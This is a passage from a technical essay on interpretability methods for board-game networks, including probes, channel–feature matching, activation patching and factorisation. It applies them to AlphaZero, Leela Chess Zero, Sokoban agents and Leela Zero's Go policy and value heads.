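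Some probes predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never". Others predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Probes that took only the matching position as input had 160 weights, and those that took the 3×3 patch around it had 1,440. Since "never" is the right answer for many squares, Bush and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to all five answers.

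The wider patch barely improved the probes on the network's activations. It improved probes on the raw input considerably, although these still did much worse. The input at a single square doesn't show plans, so a probe on the input has to use the surrounding squares as evidence. In the activations, the network has already combined the relevant information at each position. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network represents these facts at localised positions instead of distributing them over adjacent ones.

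This result is strong evidence that a probe can read a square's plan from the matching position alone, but weaker evidence that only that position holds the plan. If every position also stored its neighbours' plans, the wider patch would still add nothing, because the matching position would already hold everything the probe needed. An off-diagonal probe, trained to read one square's plan from the position next to it, would distinguish the two cases.

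A probe's failure can also have more than one explanation. McGrath and colleagues found that some facts become harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. The network may have discarded these facts, or it may now encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read. In a probe grid, a fact may also have moved to another position. If A(e4, e4) falls from one layer to the next while A(f4, e4) rises, movement is the more likely explanation. If both fall, a small nonlinear probe, checked for selectivity, may still find the fact.

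### Matching a channel to a feature

A probe combines all the channels at a position, so it can't show whether any single channel has a readable meaning. To test a channel directly, we can compare its activations with a *feature map*, a board-shaped array that gives the value of some fact at each square. The map for the player's own pawns is 1 on each square that holds one and 0 elsewhere. If a chess network turns the board around for Black, we must turn the feature map around too.

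Let a(x, y) be the channel's activation in column x and row y, and f(x, y) the feature. For a shift of dx columns and dy rows, compute the correlation

r(dx, dy) = corr( a(x + dx, y + dy), f(x, y) )

over many board states and all squares for which both places are on the board. If the channel keeps the feature in place, r is highest at (0, 0). A channel that stores everything one row further along, as some in Leela Zero do, has its peak one step away.

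Before computing r, we should subtract each neuron's average over the board states from its activations, and do the same for the feature at each square. Otherwise, a channel that is always high on the second rank would correlate with the player's pawns, which start there, even if it doesn't respond to pawns. Nearby squares can also have similar contents, which makes the peak broad. Balanced boards then help to show which shift is correct.

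Shifts of up to two squares in each direction give 25 correlations per channel, or 6,400 for the 256 channels of an AlphaZero layer. Some will be high by chance, so the channel and shift should be chosen on one set of games and scored on another. McGrath and colleagues also measured the covariance of single neurons with the input, which doesn't require choosing a feature in advance.

Correlation assumes that the activation rises in proportion to the feature. A common alternative, the *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the feature is present has a higher activation than a randomly chosen case where it is absent. It is 0.5 for an unrelated channel and 1 for a channel that separates the two cases perfectly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) on another Sokoban network of the same type. They first inspected all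 96 channels by eye and found a readable pattern in 75. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. They then used the AUC to measure how well the channels predicted actual moves at different distances into the future.

Researchers who label channels by eye also need to test whether the network uses them as labelled. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of chosen channels to zero, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board and could no longer carry plans forward in them. Zeroing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Most of this difference is not explained by the larger number of path channels, because zeroing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

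This ablation acts on each channel at every square at once, so it shows that the network uses what the channels store, but not that it uses each number for the matching square. The same network has four channels that repeat the player's next action across all squares. By editing these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the player take a different action in 99.7% of cases. The channels are easy to read and have a strong effect but carry almost no square-specific information, so a strong effect from a channel is compatible with basis alignment alone.

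### Are single channels better than random directions?

With 256 channels and many possible features, some channel will match some feature reasonably well even if the network stores features in arbitrary combinations of channels. Comparing the original channels with random rotations of them can show whether the originals match features better than arbitrary directions do. The following version of this test is an illustration.

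One can record the 256 numbers at each position over many board states, rescale each channel to have the same variance, and find the channel that best matches a chosen feature. One then multiplies all the 256-number vectors by the same random rotation matrix at every position, finds which of the 256 new directions best matches the feature, and repeats this for, say, 100 rotations. If the best original channel matches the feature better than the best new direction in almost every rotation, the feature lines up with the network's own channels more closely than chance would explain.

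The gap between channels and rotated directions can be large. Suppose that one channel matches the feature perfectly and the other 255 vary independently of it and of one another. A random rotation spreads the feature over all 256 new directions, and the best of them typically has a correlation of only about 0.2 with it. A linear probe without a penalty on its weights would do equally well before and after the rotation, because it can adjust its weights to compensate. A gap between channels and rotated directions is therefore evidence of basis alignment that good probe accuracy cannot provide.

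The same procedure can test single neurons when applied at one position at a time. The rotation must mix channels but not positions. Mixing the numbers at e4 with those at d5 would also destroy spatial alignment, so a drop in the match could come from either the loss of that alignment or the mixing of channels.

In a related intervention experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect the player by editing either the channels they had labelled or the directions that probes had found. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and editing along the probe directions in 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Single channels thus did at least as well as learned combinations of channels, which is good evidence of basis alignment in this network.

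### Patching one position or one channel

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in some of its activations by replacing them with those from another board state. An experimenter runs the network on a clean board and on a corrupted one that differs in one respect, such as a missing knight on e4, and saves the activations from both runs. The experimenter then runs the network on the clean board again, but at one layer replaces the activations at e4's position with those from the corrupted run. The later layers run as usual.

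To measure the result, pick one output, such as the log odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. The normalised effect is

E = (patched − clean) / (corrupted − clean)

If the log odds are 2 on the clean board, −2 on the corrupted board and −1 after the patch, E is (−1 − 2) / (−2 − 2) = 0.75. The patch produces three quarters of the change that the missing knight causes. An E of 0 means that the patch has no effect, and an E of 1 means that it reproduces the whole change. E can also fall outside this range. If the clean and corrupted outputs are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and E is unreliable, so such pairs should be left out.

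The same formula works for a channel or a single neuron. Larger patches tend to have larger effects, so each patch needs to be compared with others of the same size.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, by inserting clean activations into a corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023) do this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and scale the result so that 1 means fully restored behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that inserting corrupted activations shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while inserting clean ones shows which are sufficient to restore it.

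Corrupting a position and restoring it can give different answers. Suppose the network favors a capture on d5 only if c4's position indicates an attacker and d5's position indicates no defender. Corrupting either position removes the preference for the capture, but restoring only one of them in a run where both are corrupted does not bring it back. If two positions instead hold copies of the same fact and either copy is enough, corrupting one has no effect, while restoring one is sufficient. A network that repeats a fact at many positions could therefore appear not to use it if a researcher corrupts only one position at a time.

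Later layers may also make up for a damaged part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving only 30% visible.

### What should replace the old activations?

A researcher without a corrupted board can replace activations with zeros or with their average over a set of board states. Zero is a natural "off" value for many channels right after a ReLU, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it has no special meaning in general. A mean is usually closer to normal activations. Each position needs its own mean, because e1 often holds a king and e4 rarely does. Even then, the mean may not match any real board state, since it blends boards with a king on e1 and boards without one.

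*Resampled* replacements come from another real board state, so they are at least values that the network produces, though they may still clash with the rest of the board. A randomly chosen board state differs from the original in many ways, so one can't tell which difference caused a large effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend pairs of inputs that differ in one chosen respect. Patching then traces only that difference, so a position that the network uses for some other purpose will show no effect.

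To measure how much the type of corruption matters, Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts to the language model GPT-2 XL either by adding random noise to the subject or by swapping it for a similar one. The peak effect of patching was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by taking it outside the range of inputs it was trained on. For chess, a corrupted board that could occur in a game is therefore safer than noise added to the input planes.

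*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses a second, weaker network to choose how to corrupt each board. The study generates many small changes to a board, each affecting a single square or piece, and keeps those that greatly change the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. This focuses the test on whatever the stronger network does better, but it also means the results apply to this kind of difficult board, not to an average one.

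The result also depends on which output one measures. An increase of 2 in a move's logit, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities, can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Recording only whether the top move changes can miss a contribution that falls just short of changing it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of two answers. They warn that a patch that merely damages the network can also change this difference, so one should check the two logits separately.

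A test that patches activations along a probe's direction also needs to compare the effect with that of patching along other meaningful directions. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a probe for pinned pieces passed the raw-input, untrained-network and random-label controls, but patching along a placebo direction for a broader concept changed the output more than patching along the pin direction.

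### When information only passes through

Suppose the clean and corrupted boards differ only at e4. At the input, e4's position contains the entire difference, so patching it gives E = 1 in any network. Residual connections may keep much of the difference at that position for the next few layers, so a large effect at e4 in an early layer follows from the experiment's design.

In the look-ahead study of Leela Chess Zero, patching the corrupted square has the largest effect in early layers. In late layers, the largest effect comes from patching the destination of the best move, which the policy head reads directly. The result in layer 10, between these, is more informative. Patching the destination of the move two turns ahead lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averages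 0.55.

A position in a middle layer can also simply pass information along. If information about e4 has to pass through f5's position to reach g6, patching f5 will have a large effect even if the network does nothing with the information there. The same problem applies to restoring activations. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component that receives correct inputs from all the earlier layers can restore the behaviour by itself, even though the earlier layers did most of the computation.

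*Path patching* can narrow this down by sending the replaced activations to only one later component and the original activations to all the others. One could also corrupt each square b in turn, patch each position a, and put the effects into a grid like the one for probes. In a middle layer, if patching b's position has a large effect when b is corrupted and a small one when other squares are, the network's use of that position is specific to its square. If patching f5's position has a large effect whichever nearby square is corrupted, the position looks more like a junction for information from several squares.

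Even this grid shows only that the network depends on some difference at e4's position, without identifying which fact about e4 the network uses. Removing the knight changes both what occupies e4 and which squares are attacked from there. To separate these facts, a researcher needs several corruptions, such as replacing the knight with a bishop or blocking one of the bishop's lines.

### A procedure for a new network

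1. Map positions to squares, including any change of orientation between players. Work out the receptive field at each layer.
2. Choose one fact that the input supplies, such as a square's contents, and one that the network must compute, such as whether the opponent attacks the square. Put all board states from a game into the same set, either for training or for testing.
3. Train linear probes on single positions, for matching and non-matching squares. In Go, where a full grid has 130,321 pairs, sample the pairs but include all near neighbours.
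4. Run the same probes on the raw input, on an untrained copy of the network and on labels shuffled within each square. Repeat the most important comparisons on balanced boards.
5. Compare the diagonal with both the average and the best off-diagonal accuracy. If the best position is always the same distance away, correct for the shift and score it again on new games.
6. Compare probes on one position with probes on its neighbourhood. If the wider probes do much better, the network has spread the fact over several positions.
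7. Match single channels to feature maps, allowing for small shifts, and compare the best channel with the best direction under random rotations.
8. Make pairs of realistic boards that differ at one square. Patch single positions, single channels and random sets of the same size in both directions, and report the normalised effect layer by layer.
9. Vary which square differs, and record whether the patch changes the moves that involve that square or the whole output. Where an effect is large, use path patching to find out which later component depends on it.

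## What does AlphaZero's chess network store at each square's position?

Two analyses by McGrath and colleagues give the most direct evidence about individual positions in AlphaZero's network. Neither requires a list of chess concepts in advance. The first breaks a whole layer's activations into recurring patterns, and the second compares single neurons with the pieces on the board.

The linear probes from the same study can't show what the network stores at each square, because each probe takes a whole layer as input. Many of the probed facts, such as whether the player has a pair of bishops, also describe the whole board rather than a particular square. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues present the probe results as "what–when–where plots", but "where" refers only to the depth of the layer.

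### Breaking a layer into 36 patterns

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates a table of numbers by adding up a small set of patterns, none of which contains a negative number. To apply it, McGrath and colleagues rearranged a layer's 8×8×256 activations into a matrix with 64 rows, one for each position, and 256 columns, one for each channel. ReLU ensures that no entry is negative. They fitted the patterns on 10,000 inputs, which give 640,000 rows for each layer. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close as possible to the original:

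Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative entries in Ω or F

Each of the 36 rows of F is a *factor*, a fixed pattern of 256 channel values. For every square on every board, Ω holds one weight per factor, which measures how strongly that factor is present there. Twenty blocks with 36 factors each give 720 factors in all.

Suppose there are three channels, and that factor A is (2, 1, 0) and factor B is (0, 1, 3). A position where A has weight 1 and B has weight 2 then has the activations (2, 3, 6). Both factors contribute to the second channel, so its value of 3 is ambiguous even if each factor has a clear meaning. A readable factor is therefore weak evidence of basis alignment, since it may combine many channels.

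To see what a factor means, McGrath and colleagues colour each square of a board diagram by the factor's weight at the matching position. This overlay assumes that the activations line up with the squares, which the architecture doesn't enforce. The factorisation doesn't rely on that assumption, because it treats the 64 positions as an unordered list. Shuffling them would leave the best-fitting factors unchanged and only reorder their weights.

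The method therefore can't add chess geometry to the pictures. If the coloured squares follow a bishop's diagonals on many boards, that pattern must come from the network's activations. If the network shifted everything one file to the right, the diagonals would start beside the bishop. So each readable picture is a small test of whether the activations line up with the squares, as well as a clue to what the factor means.

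### Diagonals that grow with depth

Some of the readable factors mark diagonal moves. In the first layer these moves cover up to three squares, and they get longer in later layers. This fits the growth of the receptive field if "first layer" means the first residual block, which reaches three squares, rather than the single convolution before it, which reaches one. McGrath and colleagues use "layer 1" for the single convolution in their other analysis, so the two sets of layer numbers probably don't match.

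A convolutional network could compute such moves one step at a time. Let r_t(x, y) be 1 if a bishop can arrive at a square from the lower left in at most t steps, and 0 otherwise. Then

r_(t+1)(x, y) = 1 if the square at (x − 1, y − 1) holds the bishop, or if it is empty and r_t(x − 1, y − 1) = 1

Each step uses only a neighbouring square, so it fits within a 3×3 window, and it stores its result at the square where the bishop would arrive. We can't tell from the factors whether AlphaZero uses this procedure, but it would produce the lengthening diagonals that McGrath and colleagues observed.

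Another factor measures how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. The network could compute this count by adding up planes like r, one for each direction from which a piece can arrive. This factor is better evidence of spatial alignment than a map of the pieces would be, because the network has to compute the count instead of copying it from the input. In the overlay, the count for e4 appears at e4.

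Most of the factors in later layers remain unexplained, so we can't infer much about the second half of the network from these examples. We also can't use them to estimate what share of factors are spatially aligned, because choosing factors that look meaningful on the board favours the aligned ones. A factor whose weights had moved to other positions would look like noise on a board diagram, and a researcher would class it as unexplained.

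The choice of 36 factors also matters, since too few would merge separate patterns and too many could split a single one. Repeating the factorisation with, say, 24 and 72 factors would help show which pictures depend on that choice.

Later layers may also organise information around candidate moves instead of all possible moves. If an early layer records at e4 that a bishop on b1 can move there, the network has to transfer this information to b1, where the policy head reads the move. A factor involved in that step would be hard to recognise from the coloured squares alone.

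The probe results suggest a similar change with depth. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy for many concepts rises quickly, then levels off or falls, typically after layer 10. They conclude that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers. One exception is whether the opponent threatens checkmate, for which accuracy rises throughout the network.

### Which pieces go with a neuron?

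The second analysis measures whether a neuron tends to be more active when a certain piece stands on a certain square. McGrath and colleagues computed the covariance between neurons and inputs over 1.4 million board states. For neuron i and input j, with bars for averages, this is

cov(z_i, x_j) = (1/N) Σ_n (z_i,n − z̄_i)(x_j,n − x̄_j)

Here N is the number of board states, z_i,n is the neuron's activation on board state n, and x_j,n is the input. A piece input is either 0 or 1, which allows a simpler form. If the piece stands on the square in a fraction p of board states, the covariance equals

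p(1 − p) × (average activation with the piece − average activation without it)

The covariances of one neuron with the twelve piece planes can be drawn as twelve board diagrams. The colour of each square shows how much the neuron's average activation changes when the piece is there, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of positions with the piece on that square. This factor is 0.25 for a piece that is there half the time and about 0.01 for one that is there 1% of the time. A neuron would need to respond about 25 times as strongly to the rarer piece for both squares to have the same colour, so the diagrams can hide strong responses to unusual placements.

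McGrath and colleagues illustrate the method with neurons at e4's position. In layer 1, the neurons' maps show local patterns within the 3×3 window from d3 to f5, as expected after a single convolution. So the neurons line up with the board at this layer, but the architecture alone guarantees this.

They interpret some other neurons at e4 as detectors of particular types of move. The covariance leaves some doubt about this, because it measures one piece on one square at a time, while a move usually depends on several squares together. For example, a bishop on b1 can reach e4 only if c2 and d3 are empty. A neuron that detects this move would have a positive covariance with a bishop on b1 and might have negative ones with pieces on c2 and d3. But a neuron that added a point for the bishop and subtracted one for each blocking piece could have similar covariances, even if it didn't require all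 three conditions to hold at once.

### The rooks that layer 1 cannot reach

One of the layer-1 maps also shows covariance with rooks far from e4, outside the neuron's receptive field. These rooks can't influence the neuron, so their locations must be correlated with something inside the receptive field.

The stage of the game can create such a correlation. For example, a neuron at e4 might be 1 when an opposing pawn stands on e5 and 0 otherwise. Both this pawn and a rook on a1 are common early in the game and rarer later. The table uses invented figures in which the pawn and the rook are independent within each stage.

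| Board states | Rook on a1 | Opposing pawn on e5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early half | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Late half | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| All | 62.5% | 40% | 31.5% |

If the pawn and the rook were independent over the whole sample, both would be present in 25% of board states. Both are actually present in 31.5%, so the neuron's covariance with the rook is 0.315 − 0.25 = 0.065. Its covariance with the pawn is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The rook therefore appears on the map at more than a quarter of the pawn's strength, although moving the rook would never change the neuron's activation.

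AlphaZero's input also supplies castling rights at every square's position, and these are a second possible source of information about the rooks. If White is to move and still has the right to castle queenside, there must be a rook on a1. A neuron that responds to this right would therefore correlate with the rook without receiving anything from a1's position.

In layer 1, we can dismiss the distant rooks because they lie outside the neuron's receptive field. A few blocks later, the receptive field covers the whole board, and we can't tell from the map whether a rook influences the neuron or merely tends to be there when the neuron is active. The layer-1 map therefore shows how strong these accidental relationships can be. If a square has a covariance of similar size in layer 12, that shouldn't count as evidence that the neuron uses information from that square.

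### Channels that keep or change their meaning

The neuron in channel 10 at e4's position responds to the opponent's central pawns in all twenty layers. It is the study's clearest example of a neuron that keeps the same meaning and position across layers. The meaning of the neuron in channel 8, by contrast, drifts from one layer to the next.

The residual connection can account for both. Each block adds g^l to the neuron's old value z^(l−1), and as long as neither ReLU nor the cap changes the sum, the covariances add up too:

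cov(z^l, x) = cov(z^(l−1), x) + cov(g^l, x)

Each block produces a new map by adding to the previous one. If the additions are small or mostly repeat the existing pattern, the channel keeps its meaning, as channel 10 does. If each block adds a different pattern, the original gradually becomes less important, so a label that fits channel 8 in one layer may not fit it in the next, even though it is still the same entry in the grid.

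Channel 10's map may persist simply because the residual connection preserves it, even if the network no longer uses the information. Maps from an untrained copy of the network would help show how much of the persistence comes from the architecture.

The choice of e4 creates another ambiguity. All four central squares (d4, e4, d5 and e5) lie within one step of e4, so a neuron there that detects opposing pawns near its own square would look the same as one that detects them in the centre. In layer 1, channel 10 applies the same filter at every square, so away from the edges its neuron at b3 should respond to pawns around b3 as the one at e4 responds to pawns around e4. If the maps in later layers also shift with the neuron's square, channel 10 represents nearby pawns. If they highlight the centre whatever the neuron's square, the channel stores information about the centre across the whole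 board and isn't spatially aligned in the usual sense.

The network has 5,120 neurons at e4 alone, 256 in each of its twenty layers, and McGrath and colleagues discuss a handful chosen as illustrations. Their examples show that some neurons have readable maps, but not how common such neurons are. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* checks a transformer's features more systematically. It turns a proposed meaning into a rule that a program can apply to any board, then measures the rule's precision and recall on a random set of activations. For channel 10, precision would be the share of high activations that occur with an opposing pawn in the centre, and recall would be the share of boards with such a pawn that activate the neuron.

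The factor and covariance analyses are both correlational, since neither involves changing an activation. Together they are good evidence that AlphaZero's early layers store some facts at the squares they concern, including facts the network had to compute. They don't show how much of the information at each position is about that position's square, or whether AlphaZero relies on that information to choose a move.

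### Later work on convolutional chess networks

DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's weights, so outside researchers have studied Leela Chess Zero, whose older networks are convolutional. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the concept probes on a family of Leela networks with 20 residual blocks and almost the same design as AlphaZero. They tested eight concepts, plus random labels, at twelve points in training. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. The networks learned early to represent whether the player is in check, then threats to either queen. Facts about pawns were easiest to read in earlier layers.

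The same two researchers had already used these probes on networks for smaller versions of chess in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies similar methods to networks that imitate human players and finds that simple concepts are easiest to read in early layers and complex ones in later layers. These studies support the findings about depth, but they don't show where on the grid a concept is stored.

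Hammersborg and Strümke did not repeat the factorisation or the covariance analysis. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, suggests trying the factorisation on Leela Chess Zero as a starting project. Leela's weights are public, so a researcher who found a readable factor could edit it and see how the network's moves change.

Hammersborg and Strümke also tried GradCAM, a method that adds up a convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their influence on the output, and lays the result over the input. Like the factor pictures, GradCAM assumes that each position in the layer corresponds to the same square on the board. The maps highlighted important pieces, but Hammersborg and Strümke thought it safe to assume that the network also used pieces that weren't highlighted. The maps may have missed those pieces because the network had already gathered information about them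 at other squares' positions.

They then trained a new network to copy a chess network's move probabilities while a second network hid as many pieces as possible from it. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the second network gave the king about to be mated a low importance, which rose when they moved the king to a less usual square. They suggest that the new network had inferred the king's location from a rook beside the king's usual square. If so, a chess network, too, can learn to use correlations like the one behind the distant rooks.

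Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, comes closer to the factorisation. Poupart studied a convolutional Leela network and took the vector of channels at a single position, which he calls a "latent pixel", as the basic sample. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites such a vector h as a list of features f and rebuilds it from them:

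f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training makes ĥ close to h while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. Poupart combined vectors from a starting board state with vectors from either a good or a poor continuation, to find features that distinguish good continuations from poor ones.

One of the resulting features seems to concern protection. On one board, it is active on the king's square, on a square where the king is traditionally safe, and on the squares between them. Another feature is active on squares where a rook could give check or capture a knight. Like McGrath and colleagues' factors, both features suggest that the network stores information about possible moves to a square at that square's position. Poupart says he cherry-picked these features, and he chose the boards from those that activated them most.

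Poupart also measured how widely the features spread over the board, which gives a less selective result. The average entropy of their activation across squares is 2.25. This equals an even spread over about nine squares if he used natural logarithms, or about five if he used base-2 logarithms. Either way, the features are much more concentrated than if they occurred equally often on all 64 squares. Rare features tend to have low entropy because they have few chances to appear, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Poupart counts none of the features designed to separate good from poor continuations as rare, and their average entropy is still only 2.33.

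Leela, like AlphaZero, flips the board for Black, so each position in the network matches a different square after a single move. This makes it harder to compare two board states from the same game. Poupart found that features could look different for White and Black, and suggests comparing boards with the same player to move.

Researchers have also studied whether people can learn from AlphaZero's activations. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched them for concepts that chess players might not know, and the researchers taught these concepts to four grandmasters through example puzzles. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that all four improved. This is evidence that the concepts are meaningful, but it doesn't show which positions in the network hold them.

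*Playing Dumb* (2026) adds interventions to concept probing in Maia-2, a network whose convolutional layers feed two transformer blocks. It trains a sparse autoencoder on each block, looks for features that match 93 labelled chess concepts, and steers the model with features from the second block. But each of Maia-2's tokens covers the whole board, so the edited features have no positions that correspond to squares. The experiment also doesn't test whether the convolutional layers keep each square's information at that square's position.

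## When does a board-shaped network store information away from its square?

The clearest exceptions to spatial alignment come from Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. Its weights are public, so Haoxing Du could trace its outputs back through them as well as look at its activations (*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, 2023). The largest version has 40 residual blocks, which Du calls layers 0 to 39, with 256 channels each.

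Most of the information Du examined is stored at the square it describes. The main exceptions are how good it would be to pass and who is winning, neither of which belongs to any one square.

### What stays in place

Du fed each layer's activations into the policy head, skipping the layers in between. This technique, known as the *logit lens*, comes from research on language models. The policy head was trained only on the output of layer 39, so it can give sensible results for an earlier layer only if that layer already stores the relevant information at the same positions and in much the same channels.

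The shape of the board is recognisable even at layer 0. On Du's two example boards, the moves that stand out at layer 10 are already close to the network's final choices. But across 50 boards from real games, the move probabilities at each layer become similar to the final ones only after layer 30.

This is good evidence of spatial alignment, but only for information that affects the choice of move. The policy head reduces the 256 channels to two weighted sums at each position. Information that affects neither sum could be stored anywhere on the grid without changing the result.

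Individual channels also keep their roles, and some mark each player's stones in every layer. Channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities, and even at layer 0 it is active only on empty intersections. Du multiplied this channel's activations by one fitted number per layer before comparing them with the final probabilities, because probabilities depend on the size of the moves' scores as well as their order. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give two moves probabilities of 88% and 12%, while scores of 4 and 0 give 98% and 2%. As a control, Du scaled the average of all the channels in the same way.

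Some channels change their role partway through the network. ReLU makes this easy because a block can add a large negative number to a channel, so that ReLU sets the channel to zero and later blocks can use it for something else.

### The top row and the value of passing

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, so Leela Zero outputs 362 scores, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing. Its policy head first combines the 256 channels into two planes. A linear layer then computes every score from all 722 numbers in the two planes, using 261,364 weights. Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, this head could compute the score for an intersection from information stored anywhere on the board.

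Du found that the trained weights use almost none of this freedom. They amount to two copies of the identity, one of them displaced by a row. If x is the column and y the row, counted from the top, then approximately

score(x, y) = α · A(x, y + 1) + β · B(x, y)

Plane B holds information about each intersection at the matching position, while plane A holds it one row lower. This leaves the top row of A free, and the score for passing depends mainly on that row.

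| Row of the grid | Plane A | Plane B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | Value of passing | Moves in row 1 |
| 2 | Moves in row 1 | Moves in row 2 |
| 10 | Moves in row 9 | Moves in row 10 |
| 19 (bottom) | Moves in row 18 | Moves in row 19 |

The shift pushes the bottom row of the board out of plane A, but the network can still score moves in that row because plane B contains them.

The policy head can't produce the shift, because a 1×1 convolution doesn't move anything between positions. The shift must happen in the residual blocks, and Du found it there. Channel 24, which contributes most strongly to plane A, looks like channel 166 moved down one row at layer 39. A researcher who laid channel 24 over a board diagram would see every recommended move one row too low.

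Edges are a sensible place to store global information because players use them less than the rest of the board. Du asks why the network doesn't use the corners, where there is even less play. One possible reason is that a convolution can easily shift a whole plane, which frees an entire row or column at once. To free only the corners, the network would have to treat a few intersections differently from all the others.

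Plane B contributes weakly to the score for passing, and the third row from the bottom counts more than any other part of the board. From these weights, Du also predicted that a board whose best moves lie on that row would have a higher pass probability than the same board turned so that those moves lie elsewhere.

Du built four such boards, which are equivalent under the symmetries of Go. The network gave them essentially the same move probabilities, but its pass probability was two to three times as high for the predicted board as for the others. If passing is unlikely and the other scores stay the same, this means the score for passing was higher by between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

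Du made the prediction from the weights before looking at the outputs, so the result is stronger evidence than a label chosen by looking at pictures. But the test covers only one set of artificial boards, and the weights predicted the direction of the change, not its size. It also tests the small contribution from plane B, where information stays in place. Editing the top row of plane A and measuring how the pass probability changes could test the main route. It is still unclear how the network computes the value of passing and moves it to the top row.

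### How a convolution finds the edge

To treat the top row differently, a convolutional network must be able to detect it, and zero padding makes this possible. Suppose a kernel with a weight of 1 at its centre and −1 directly above passes over a plane of ones. Below the top row, it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Along the top row, the value above the centre is a zero from the padding, so the kernel gives 1 − 0 = 1. The output plane therefore marks only the top row.

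Leela Zero's input has two planes for the player's colour, one filled with ones when Black is to move and the other when White is, so it always contains a plane of ones. AlphaGo Zero had only the first, which was all zeros on White's turn. A plane of zeros surrounded by more zeros doesn't show where the board ends, so the network received clearer information about the board's edge when playing Black. According to Du, this caused a slight bias in Black's favour, which Leela Zero's extra plane corrects.

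The missing clue should matter mostly in the first convolution. If a filter adds a positive constant to its output, it turns a plane of zeros into positive numbers, and the next convolution can detect where they end. Stones also never appear outside the board, which gives the network another clue.

Experiments on image networks show how much location information can arise in this way. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They trained a small readout, a single 3×3 convolution without padding, to produce a fixed pattern from the activations, such as brightness that rises steadily from left to right. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and the true pattern.

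| Input to the readout | Photographs | All-black images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 activations | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.93 | 0.99 |

An all-black image looks the same everywhere, so any information about an activation's position in the image must come from how the networks process the borders. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a longer study, found that zero padding causes networks to encode location, and that they can't do so without padding.

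### Checkerboards and the expected result

Leela Zero's value head combines the 256 channels into a single plane of 361 numbers. These feed 256 hidden units, whose weighted sum determines the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Du found that only 55 of the hidden units have much effect on it. Six raise the expected result and 49 lower it. The other 201 have weights of almost zero.

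Both groups read the plane in a checkerboard pattern, and the two patterns are offset by one column. A high number therefore counts for the player at one position and against the player at the neighbouring one. If a channel raised the whole plane by the same amount, the effects would tend to cancel. To represent a winning board, the network has to produce a plane that alternates in the same way, and Du often saw such patterns in the activations.

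When these patterns are drawn on a board diagram, the contrast between a bright position and a dark one next to it comes only from how the value head uses the plane. A reader could easily mistake it for an important difference between the two intersections.

Du says the checkerboards store global information. The weights show where the value head gets its input, but not what determines the number at each position. Each number might reflect who controls the surrounding area, with the sign reversed at alternate positions, in which case the information would still be local. One could test this by changing stones in one corner and recording whether the checkerboard changes only there or across the whole board.

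The cause of the pattern is also unknown. Earlier research traced checkerboards in image networks to strided convolutions, which move the kernel several pixels at a time, and linked some less regular patterns to pooling layers. Leela Zero has neither strided convolutions nor pooling layers, and Du knew of no previous case of checkerboards in such a network.

### A distant stone in channel 118

Some information has to move away from its square because a move can depend on a distant stone. In Go, a *ladder* is a chase in which the attacker threatens to capture a group of stones on every turn. The fleeing stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them. If one of the defender's stones already stands on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. This stone, called a *ladder breaker*, can be far from where the ladder starts.

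Many Go programs rely on separate code to work out ladders. KataGo, for example, receives the answers as part of its input. Leela Zero has to work them out itself, which is one reason Du chose to study it.

Du made 50 pairs of boards, and the two boards in each pair differed only in whether there was a breaker. Black was always the attacker and always to move, and the ladder always ran from the upper right to the lower left. The ladder's starting place and the breaker's location varied. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judges other lengths much less accurately. This may be because players rarely play ladders out, which makes long ones rare in the training games.

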